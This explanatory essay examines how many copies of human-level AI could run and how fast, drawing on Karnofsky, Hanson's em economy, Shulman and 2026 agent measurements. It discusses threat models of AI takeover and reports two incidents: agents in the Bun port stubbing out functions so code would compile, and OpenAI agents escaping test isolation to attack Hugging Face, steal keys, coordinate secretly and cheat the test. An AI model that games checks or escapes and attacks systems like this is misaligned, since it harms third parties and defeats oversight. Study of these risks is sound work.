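In late 2024, the assumption that human-level AI would be cheap to run began to look doubtful. OpenAI's o3 was a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before answering. At its highest setting, it cost about $3,000 to solve one puzzle from the ARC-AGI test. In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), Ryan Kidd challenged Karnofsky by name, arguing that nobody could run hundreds of millions of the first human-level AIs if they were that expensive. He expected new models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had assumed, which would reduce Karnofsky's 317 million copies to 317,000. He became less worried about the speed and number of the first such systems and slightly more worried about their quality.

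The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that if a developer improves a model by using 100 times as much computing power on each task, it can run the model on only 1 per cent as many tasks at once. He thinks the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study these systems and show them to world leaders before they had much effect on the economy.

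Several readers of Kidd's post thought the high cost would be temporary. The writer Gwern replied that an AI laboratory gains more from an expensive model by using it to train the next one. The expensive model searches for a good answer, the laboratory deletes the dead ends, and the new model learns to reach the answer directly. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. A slow search through possible moves improved on the program's first guesses, and DeepMind trained the program to make the better moves with less searching. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in Go, mathematics and programming. It is less clear that the method would make political judgement or laboratory science cheap.

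Another reader noted that a leading laboratory could stop developing new models and use all its computers to run the one it had. That would not help a thief or an escaped AI with few computers, but he had always worried more about the laboratories.

Kidd wrote that running costs were falling about tenfold a year, a rate that would cancel a thousandfold increase in three years. By October 2025 the comparison with wages had changed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a programmer's debugging for $1 to $10, when the programmer would cost $50 to $100. This estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not settle the price of human-level AI, which would also have to do the tasks GPT-5 could not.

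Epoch AI also estimated how many workers' worth of such tasks OpenAI's computers could do. It put GPT-5's output at 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so the output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by an estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gives only about 100,000 people. Karnofsky's estimate of 10¹⁴ would give a little over a million.

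Yudkowsky and Soares give a lower number in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page from the online supplement to their book. They think about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. They are counting running copies, whereas Epoch AI counts workdays of output. They also doubt that one instance will ever be much like one person. They think the exact number hardly matters, because computers usually do something on an enormous scale soon after they can first do it. Speech recognition, for example, needed the most expensive machines for only a few years.

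In 2026, the amount of work done by AI has grown more slowly than spending on it. The investor Tunguz, summarising a September report from OpenAI, writes that a 40-fold increase in spending on computing produced three times the hours of work, so each hour cost about 13 times as much. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Cheap tokens therefore don't guarantee cheap workers, and an AI that needs a human supervisor can't be multiplied 300 million times, because the number of supervisors is limited.

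### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky's AIs are dangerous only as a group, so the danger depends heavily on whether they cooperate. One Forum reader suggested that if powerful AIs pursue their goals to the extreme, even a small difference in their goals could set them against each other, and that early rivalry might give people time to react. Another asked why AIs built for different purposes wouldn't differ as much as humans do. Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the essay's scope and had no clear answer. He thought that if developers made the AIs in very similar ways, there was at least a reasonable chance that they would share many goals or find it easier to work with each other than with people.

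Copies of one system seem the best candidates for cooperation. The forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* imagines a colony of fast-running human emulations with identical values. The poster thinks the emulations could experiment on copies of their own brains and run many virtual laboratories, and that this would probably be enough to develop a technology that could end the world. But copies with identical values can still conflict. If each copy most wants to keep itself running, they will compete for the same computers.

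A critic in the discussion objected that this was no longer human-level AI, because minds that coordinate perfectly and think faster than people by as much as computers do arithmetic faster are together a superintelligence, whatever each is like alone. The critic thought someone would probably pay a huge amount for the first human-level system long before it could run at a decent speed, and that it might stay fifty times slower than a person for decades. At that speed, Karnofsky's 317 million copies would do the thinking of about 6 million people, and each copy would take almost a year to make a plan that takes a person a week.

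Another participant argued that an AI wouldn't need speed or copies to kill everyone. A single AI with the abilities of an ambitious, charismatic and methodical human might manage it, and history is no reassurance, because hardly any such human has patiently tried. Someone answered that many people have tried to exterminate a particular group and very few have succeeded, to which the reply was that some did.

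### Defenders with AIs of their own

Karnofsky considers the objection that the people under attack would have AIs too, so a balance of power between companies and governments would stop any one of them from bringing down civilisation. He replies that only the totals matter, with all the AIs on one side and all the humans on the other. This reply depends on his assumption that the AIs coordinate, so that those guarding computer networks join those attacking them. If most of the defending AIs stay loyal, the attackers face an equally skilled and possibly larger population that also has the law, the power stations and the armies on its side.

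A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about AI takeover, argued that if human-level AIs exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the later systems will appear in a very different world. People could use those years to strengthen their defenses by having AIs repair security holes and test other AIs. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, since revolutions can start very suddenly. One reader thought that people would unite more readily against AIs than in a civil war, because almost everyone would be on the same side, but did not insist on this, given humanity's poor record on global problems.

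In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether individual ability brings much power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because millions of people have built up the necessary knowledge and organisation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

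This is a strong argument against a single human-level AI taking over the world, but a much weaker one against Karnofsky, who imagines a population of AIs the size of a large country. Grace herself thinks AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating. Her point that AIs may have no wages, property or vote is more damaging to Karnofsky. If their owners collect what they earn, a large workforce of AIs makes its owners rich without gaining power itself. Karnofsky's AIs would have to steal or hide their earnings, or find people to hold the money for them.

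Grace also points out that people will have AI tools that don't pursue goals of their own, so AI agents should be compared with people who use such tools. If the two perform about equally well, employers have a reason to prefer the people, whom they understand and trust more. She expects agents to keep an advantage in fast-changing situations, where stopping to consult a tool takes too long.

Grace considers the amount of new thinking an open empirical question, and thinks only the part that AIs devote to gaining power counts towards a takeover. If 317 million copies could secretly spend 1 per cent of their time on gaining power, they would do as much work as about 3 million copies working on it full-time, which is about thirty times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. With 317,000 copies, the same share would equal the work of about 3,000 full-time copies.

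## Hanson's economy of fast brain emulations

Karnofsky's AIs are dangerous because they act together, whereas the members of a similar population in Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) compete with one another for work. The book is the most detailed account so far of a world of fast human-like minds, and Hanson expects most of those minds to think their lives are good.

Hanson calls brain emulations "ems". He assumes that within about a century people will be able to scan a human brain and run copies of it cheaply, and that no other kind of AI will have reached human level by then. He then applies standard economics, physics and social science to a world where anyone can copy a worker like software. For simplicity, he also assumes competitive markets and little regulation. Neuroscientists in his scenario understand brains too poorly to redesign them beyond a few tweaks, so emulations differ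 from the original humans in speed and number but not much in ability. According to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Hanson's book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

### Speeds and what they cost

In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson suggests that emulations could run at anything from a million times slower than a person to a million times faster, and that over this range the cost of running one is proportional to its speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains why. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but the same amount of memory, because it stores the same brain. If computing at human speed costs a per hour and memory costs m per hour, then at a speed factor of S an emulation costs

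C = aS + m

per ordinary hour. Dividing by S gives the cost of a subjective hour, a + m/S. For a fast emulation m/S is negligible, so an hour of thought costs about the same at 100 times human speed as at 10,000 times. For a very slow one, memory is most of the bill, and slowing down further saves almost nothing.

One emulation at 1,000 times human speed therefore costs as much as 1,000 emulations at human speed. Davidson assumed the same one-for-one tradeoff between speed and number of copies for language models. Hanson expects bosses and software engineers to run faster than other workers. He also expects firms to speed up the workers on any part of a project that has fallen behind.

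Hanson puts the typical speed of emulations at about 1,000 times human speed, and in a later chapter, *Variations*, he says this estimate should be right to within a factor of four. One reason for this speed is that workers need to meet. Two emulations can talk in virtual reality without noticing a lag if a signal can travel between them and back within their reaction time. If a human reaction time is a tenth of a second, an emulation running 1,000 times faster has a reaction time of 100 microseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so Hanson's limit for such meetings is a distance of 15 kilometres. At Bostrom's speed of 10,000 the limit would be 1.5 kilometres, and at a million it would be 15 metres. Much faster minds could not meet across a city without noticing a lag, and much slower ones would see their jobs change before their careers were over. Hanson thinks the first emulations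 will run at about human speed, that most will soon move to the faster pace, and that typical speeds may then slowly fall as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

### Growth, wages and biological humans

*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, notes that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every month or so. Two years of monthly doubling would multiply it by about 17 million.

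Hanson's emulation economy grows fast mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines. In a textbook model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent. Doubling both doubles output, and the economy can then grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson counts the idea that fast thinking is the main cause among the myths about growth, and writes that the speed of emulations "should not much increase growth". This fits his rule about cost, since the same hardware does the same amount of thinking whether it runs a few fast minds or many slow ones.

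Hanson bases his estimate of a few weeks on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass, and on how growth sped up from foraging to farming to industry. The historical pattern covers only three eras, and he calls such precedents a weak basis for expectations. A month would feel like 83 years to an emulation running at the typical speed, so the economy would seem to it to grow more slowly than ours does to us. The emulation era might last a year or two of ordinary time.

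Emulations would be cheap to copy, so if one earns more than the rent on its hardware, someone can profit by making another, and the extra workers push wages down until the profit disappears. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the hardware cost once about 1,000 people's emulations are competing for jobs and developers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks. Most emulations would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work. They would live in comfortable virtual worlds, without hunger or illness, and work for half or more of their waking hours. At any moment, most would be short-lived copies that work on a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson thinks they would regard this as forgetting an afternoon rather than dying.

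Biological humans could not earn wages in competition with such workers. Hanson expects them to live far from the emulations' cities, on returns from their investments. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink, but the total would still rise fast. A person who owned nothing would get none of this, and Hanson advises readers to hold assets that don't depend on wages. He admits that the outcome for humans is harder to predict because they matter so little to the new economy. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the whole analysis tacitly treats emulations as fully human. He says an author who was really agnostic about that would have spent about half the book on biological humans.

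### Whether emulations would keep to the rules

The comfortable retirement depends on emulations leaving human property alone. Hanson expects them to do so, much as people today rarely rob or kill pensioners, mainly because they would use the same laws to keep peace among themselves. He also expects them to be divided into rival "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, with shifting political coalitions.

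Carl Shulman challenged the point about property in *“Evicting” Brain Emulations* (2008), which discusses an earlier version of Hanson's scenario. He imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice in a Google server farm. When a new programming language appears, copies of Bob who know it charge less, and the Alices can no longer pay their rent, so Google will soon delete them all. Shulman asks whether the Alices would accept this peacefully when they could use politics or violence to seize the money they need and most other emulations expect the same fate. The owners of capital are likely to lose it if emulations are not reliably obedient, but if emulations are obedient enough to accept deletion by the million, someone could use such a workforce to take over the world.

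Hanson has since argued that emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before they are copied, including that life ends when they can no longer pay for it. He points out that farmers long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them. This leaves a way out of Shulman's dilemma, because someone who accepts a harsh law need not obey a person who orders them to break it. But somebody would have to carry out the evictions, and if emulations who expected to be evicted later did that job, their loyalty would be in doubt too.

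Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers the case in which the copies are loyal. A superorganism is a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's state at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. The same procedure would keep the group loyal, because its managers could test one emulation thoroughly, copy it as often as they liked, and replace each copy before experience changed its values.

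Shulman gives the example of two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That loss would be a disaster for ordinary people, but for a superorganism it would be little different from routine deletion, because it could soon replace the dead copies using captured resources.

Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps reverting to a single saved copy therefore loses much of its ability to innovate. Organisms and small teams share values closely, but nations do so much less, and property, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains from cooperation. He says Shulman has shown at most that organisations of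 emulations would be somewhat larger than ours.

Hanson's evidence from nature and history comes from creatures that nobody could copy from a saved state, so it may understate how large a loyal group could become. His point about innovation is stronger, but a superorganism would only have to remain the most productive group long enough to win. Suppose one economy doubles every four weeks and its rival every five. If they start at the same size, the first is six times as large after a year. With doubling times of 12 and 15 years, the same gap would take 156 years to open. Shulman argues more generally that growth this fast could quickly give one country a decisive lead in wealth and arms.

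Hanson and Shulman make the same assumptions about the emulations' ability and speed. In Hanson's scenario, the emulations compete under shared laws and humans live on their investments. In Shulman's, the emulations can form a single bloc strong enough to govern or destroy everyone else. The difference comes from what the emulations want and how well they coordinate.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights over computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. Such theft is a serious problem for Hanson's scenario, where the workers themselves run on computers. A thief who copied a skilled emulation and stole enough computing time would have a large workforce without paying to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research, but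 think openness could increase the danger if computers can't be made secure.

They also conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. An early emulation would be safer because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson reaches a similar view by asking which of three requirements (computers, scans and models of brain cells) is met last. If computers come last, people can see the change coming, and it spreads slowly. The change is sudden and comes without warning if the cell models are last, because the scans and the spare computing power already exist.

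### Whether a copied person stays human in the relevant sense

An emulation would start with human values, which seems safer than starting with a goal like calculating pi. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to a later chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives two reasons he doubts this. An emulation might need to be more accurate to preserve a person's values than to do useful work, so a profitable emulation could arrive before a trustworthy one. Humans are also often not very nice. In the discussion below the guide, one reader proposed emulating elephants because they don't hunt or wage war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

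Even a perfect copy of a kind person would live in conditions that no one has experienced. Copying would give one person's flaws to millions of workers, and employers would choose whom to copy mainly for productivity. Hanson expects this to favour honest and agreeable people, since they make good colleagues, but people with these traits would not necessarily be safe in command of an army.

Shulman expects that most experimental edits to an emulated brain's software would leave it impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. If a small gain in productivity decides who can pay for hardware, competition could force everyone to adopt edits that also risk insanity or altered values. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes a dystopia that begins with uploaded minds, and Shulman cites it for the worry that such competition could eliminate happiness, humour and even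 consciousness. Hanson thinks the brain's complexity makes a complete loss of major human capacities unlikely, and instead expects weaker interests in art, sex or parenting.

A fast emulation would also be cut off from ordinary people. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-second pause in a conversation would last 17 minutes for the emulation, and a day would last 2.7 years. Hanson's emulations have colleagues at their own speed, so they would not be lonely, but he expects different speeds to produce different cultures. A single emulation in a laboratory would have nobody to talk to at its own speed, and its builders could leave it alone for more than a year of its time by going home overnight.

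Other humans have usually limited how far anyone could impose their values. A dictator eventually dies, and until then needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. Shulman describes a government staffed by copies of one trusted emulation, perhaps with one copy watching each resident, and with fresh copies replacing old ones so that their loyalty doesn't change. He points out that such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. Humans have wanted both, so we can't predict which to expect just because the original was human.

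### A second transition

Emulation would not remove the risk from other kinds of AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks that emulation probably makes the first transition to machine intelligence safer, but that a second transition, to AI that isn't an emulation, may follow. Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, calls emulation "not a stable resting point".

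Let e be the chance of catastrophe from emulations, a₂ the chance from artificial AI that arrives after them, and a₁ the chance from artificial AI that arrives first. Emulation makes the whole process safer only if

1 − (1 − e)(1 − a₂) < a₁

If a₁ were 20 per cent and e were 10 per cent, for example, a₂ would have to be below about 11 per cent, so emulations would need to cut the risk from artificial AI almost in half.

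Bostrom gives some reasons why it might. The new AI would face a large population that already thought fast, and the gap in ability between the AI and those trying to control it would be smaller. The group leading in emulation might also be far enough ahead to work without rushing. Computers would seem slow to fast researchers, who might then rely more on theory and less on brute force, and so better understand what they were building. They could still be careless about the AI's aims. The interval might also be very short for everyone else. Hanson expects the emulations' economy to double many times before non-emulation AI catches up, but at one doubling a month, it could still catch up within a few years.

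Research on brain emulation may do harm even if nobody completes an emulation. Bostrom warns that it could lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying a person. A project is likely to produce working models of parts of the brain long before it can reproduce a whole mind, and AI developers could use those models immediately. Researchers may also fill gaps in their data by training the emulation until it performs well. Such training makes it more capable but not necessarily more like the person, which weakens the reason for trusting it. On this view, a project that solved most of the problem could be worse than one that failed early or succeeded completely.

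Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Sandberg reached a different conclusion: emulation research might not help AI developers much. A team can copy a brain's structure without understanding the algorithms the brain carries out. This argument applies better to scanning and mapping than to research on how neurons learn, because an emulation must reproduce that learning too. The harm would also be smaller if AI developers had already found equally good methods.

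Hanson says in a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, that he now fears the world of his book will come later than he had hoped, though he still sees a substantial chance that emulations will be the first human-level AI. He expects AI of some kind to run the world eventually, with everyone else at its mercy, just as farmers displaced foragers and industrial societies displaced farmers. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants and does not much mind if their values differ from ours, provided their lives are worthwhile and their civilisation keeps growing. Many people who fear AI would count that future as an existential catastrophe, even if it came about through trade and nobody planned a takeover.

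## How fast AI agents worked in 2026

Bostrom's speed factor of 10,000 and Hanson's of 1,000 are assumptions about machines that nobody has built, but people can time existing AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes a step with a tool, such as a code editor or a web browser, reads the result and chooses the next step. The agents of 2026 were far better at some kinds of intellectual work than at others. They were strongest at software, so they test premise 2 mainly for that kind of work.

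People use three numbers when discussing an agent's speed. Output speed is how many tokens the model produces per second. Task time is how much ordinary time the agent takes to finish a job. Time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage and doesn't depend on the agent's speed, although the name suggests a duration.

### Tokens per second

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second and, in another measurement, at 71. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 runs at 52.8, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and has a fast mode that is about 2.5 times as fast. Models run much faster on specialised chips. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) advertises up to 750 tokens a second for Astra's predecessor on the company's own hardware. Smaller models are faster still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*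 (2026) claims more than 1,000 for a small coding model, and KDnuggets' *Top 5 Super Fast LLM API Providers* lists up to 3,115 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model well below the frontier.

The multiples below use three-quarters of a word per token and rough everyday human speeds of 40 words a minute for typing and 240 for reading.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of typing speed | Multiple of reading speed |
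|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 | 60 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 to 71 | 60 to 80 | 10 to 13 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 150 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | 840 | 140 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | 1,100 | 190 |
| gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras chips | up to 3,115 | 3,500 | 580 |

These multiples compare rates of handling text. Comparing speeds of thought gives different multiples, depending on the estimate used for humans. Davidson's figure of ten tokens a second for a thinking person would make Astra, at 71 tokens a second, about 7 times as fast. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute would make it about 43 times as fast. Jang, in *Ultra Instinct*, equates human conscious perception with one token a second, which would make Astra 71 times as fast.

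Jang starts from an estimate that people consciously take in about 10 bits of information a second. Choosing one token from a list of 1,024 conveys exactly 10 bits. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the research behind the estimate in *Import AI 384*. A group at Caltech put typing at 10 bits a second and competitive Rubik's cube solving at 11.8, although the senses gather at least a billion bits a second. The group suggests that people get by at this pace because our ancestors lived where threats developed slowly. Snails live in an even slower world and are safe there until they try to cross a highway. Clark considers this difference in speed the best argument for AI risk.

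But 10 bits a second measures a person's output, and the brain may do a great deal of work to produce it. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a bishop conveys only a few bits, less than a second's worth at that rate, though she has been thinking the whole time.

The amount of thought per token also varies between machines. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on its main set of tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 used 78,000. If both produced tokens at the same rate, Astra would finish in about a third of the time. A model with a high output speed can still be slow to reply, because it may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning first. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, Astra takes 214 seconds to begin its answer at its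 highest reasoning setting. Jang pointed out that even the half-second delay of ordinary chatbots in 2025 was longer than the gap people leave between turns in a conversation.

### Task time and METR's time horizon

A better estimate of the speed factor is the time a person takes to do a job divided by the time an agent takes to do it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete successfully. METR attributes this largely to agents needing fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. It gives no exact ratio because an agent's time varies a good deal with the company running the model and the tools around it.

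"Several times" is far below the multiples in the table, and it applies only to successful attempts. Suppose an agent is five times as fast as a person on each attempt but succeeds only half the time. If its failures were random and easy to spot, it would need two attempts on average, making it 2.5 times as fast as a person. But failures are not random. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it faster would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

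METR's time horizon measures something else. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. In its usual form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human expert and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is h, because the formula gives a probability of one half when t equals h. The agent's own working time appears nowhere in it. An agent that spent ten minutes on each task and one that spent ten hours could have the same horizon.

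METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. This doesn't mean that the model could work alone for nearly five hours or that it took that long to do the work. METR treats its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Most of its tasks involve software, and when METR applied the method to work that depends on reading a computer screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

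The horizon still matters to the argument from speed, because METR counts only work that people can't easily divide up. It would class a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A mind that thinks 100 times as fast as a person but starts to fail after an hour's worth of human work cannot use its speed to do a century's worth of research. It also needs a long horizon, and progress in either speed or horizon does not guarantee progress in the other.

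Task times also fall without any change in output speed. In simulations of computer-use tasks, OpenAI found that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded at 72.6 per cent of tasks, compared with about 75 minutes and 65.7 per cent for its predecessor. To calculate a speed factor from these figures, we would also need to know how long people take to do the same tasks.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

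Bun is a program that developers use to run and build JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language that automatically prevents many such mistakes. The job took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

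Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's model, how to translate common patterns from one language to the other. Agents then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, in which one agent did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections, before the cycle repeated. At the peak, 64 agents together wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, though none of it worked yet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the drafting at about two days. The agents spent most of the remaining time fixing some 16,000 errors that stopped the code from compiling, and then getting it to pass Bun's existing tests.

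In calendar time, the agents finished the port about 33 times as fast as Sumner's imagined team would have, mostly because there were many of them and they worked around the clock. Three engineers work roughly 6,000 hours in a year. If all 64 agents had run for the whole 11 days, they would have worked almost 17,000 hours, so each hour of an agent's time would have replaced only about 20 minutes of an engineer's. Since 64 was the peak number of agents, each hour must have replaced more than that. Even if the average was only 16 agents, each would have been about 1.4 times as fast as an engineer.

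The token count suggests the same. The agents produced 690 million output tokens over the 11 days, or about 726 a second. Each of the 64 agents therefore averaged about 11 tokens a second, close to Davidson's assumption for a thinking person and well below the output speed of a frontier model in constant use. Agents also had to read files, wait for programs to run and wait for one another. Sumner had forgotten to pay for faster disk access on the rented computer, so a single slow search could stop all reading and writing for minutes.

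The port was unusually easy to divide, because it had 1,448 files, and unusually easy to check. Bun's tests are written in a different language from Bun itself, so the agents could run the same tests, which make more than a million checks, on the new version. Few jobs have such a complete definition of success. Karnofsky's population of copies would do best on work like this, and a single very fast mind would have less of an advantage.

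Sumner was also essential to the project. For most of the 11 days he watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes after he first set them to work on all the files, they began undoing one another's changes, and he had to restrict which commands they could use. Later, some agents that had been told to make the code compile did so by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and within a few hours they had stopped.

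Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the estimate of three engineers for a year is his own. However, there is independent evidence that the port was real. Willison (2026), a programmer with no part in the project, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Sumner reports that the port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed.

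### Waiting for a person

OpenAI's researchers also spend much of their time directing agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. People had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. High-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote.

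One intervention can remove most of a fast agent's speed advantage. If a job takes a person six hours, an agent with a speed factor of 10 does it in 36 minutes. If the agent has to stop once for advice and the researcher takes an hour to reply, the job takes 96 minutes, so the agent is less than four times as fast as a person. An agent that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person does its own work in 22 seconds, but the job still takes just over an hour. However fast the agent becomes, it can't do this job more than six times as fast as a person unless the researcher replies sooner or lets it continue without asking.

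Companies therefore have a reason to stop requiring human approval for each step as agents get faster. People then have to notice problems afterwards, and OpenAI learned in July 2026 how long that could take.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the tests and tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, as Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board as they tried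 to get past the test.

The main events were as follows, with the details of the attack from Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and those of OpenAI's response from Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*:

- **9 July:** At 02:28 UTC, the agents take the first action that Hugging Face later recovered from its records.
- **11 July:** They enter the systems that run Hugging Face's live service.
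- **13 July:** Hugging Face cuts off their access.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an attack by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI contacts the company about it, without realising that the agents are its own.
- **19 July:** OpenAI identifies a breach of its internal systems and begins to cancel the affected passwords and keys.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some keys that the agents had taken, learns that it already has, and realises that both companies have been investigating the same incident.

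On 20 July OpenAI also temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, and it later paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, so some of the agents' activity began before the first action in Hugging Face's records.

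The agents were much quicker than the people responsible for them. According to Willison's timeline, they gained administrator rights across several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours. The investigators found that within four hours, agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test. Hugging Face stopped them about four days after their first recorded action, but OpenAI took 11 days to recognise the attack as its own.

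It is less clear that fast thinking made the difference. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, or roughly three a minute over the whole attack. Divided among 700 agents, that is about one action per agent every four hours, although an agent may do a lot of thinking between actions. A team of human intruders could enter three commands a minute. But most of the actions led nowhere (Fortune, 2026), and people would find it much harder to continue day and night through thousands of dead ends. Hugging Face said that agents like these greatly increase how many routes an attacker can test, how quickly the attacker can replace a failed one, and how much evidence defenders have to read. Only the second is a matter of speed, and many agents working in parallel would help with that too.

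Slow human thinking was only part of the reason for OpenAI's delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Even after reading Hugging Face's public announcement, OpenAI took four more days to make the connection. A slower attack might have gone unrecognised for just as long, because no one at OpenAI had compared notes with anyone at Hugging Face.

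### Loss of control through speed

A car's stopping distance has two parts. If the car travels at speed v, the driver takes a time t to react, and the brakes then slow it at a rate a, it stops after

d = vt + v² / (2a)

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* explains how AI could be dangerous simply because events move too fast. It uses the example of a driver at 108 kilometres an hour, who travels 30 metres in the one second it takes to react, however good the brakes are. People also need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. AI may bring very rapid changes, which could eventually come so quickly that people have almost no part in what happens. AI Impacts argues that if people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

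Unlike the argument in numbered premises, this one doesn't depend on a machine whose aims conflict with human survival, but its last step is itself a substantial claim. AI Impacts itself raises the objection that deliberate steering may not have had much to do with civilisation's survival so far. People have also adapted to many fast changes that nobody planned, and the same reasoning would seem to count against many other technologies. Extinction would be an extremely rare event, so an argument that it will happen needs more support than an argument that accidents will.

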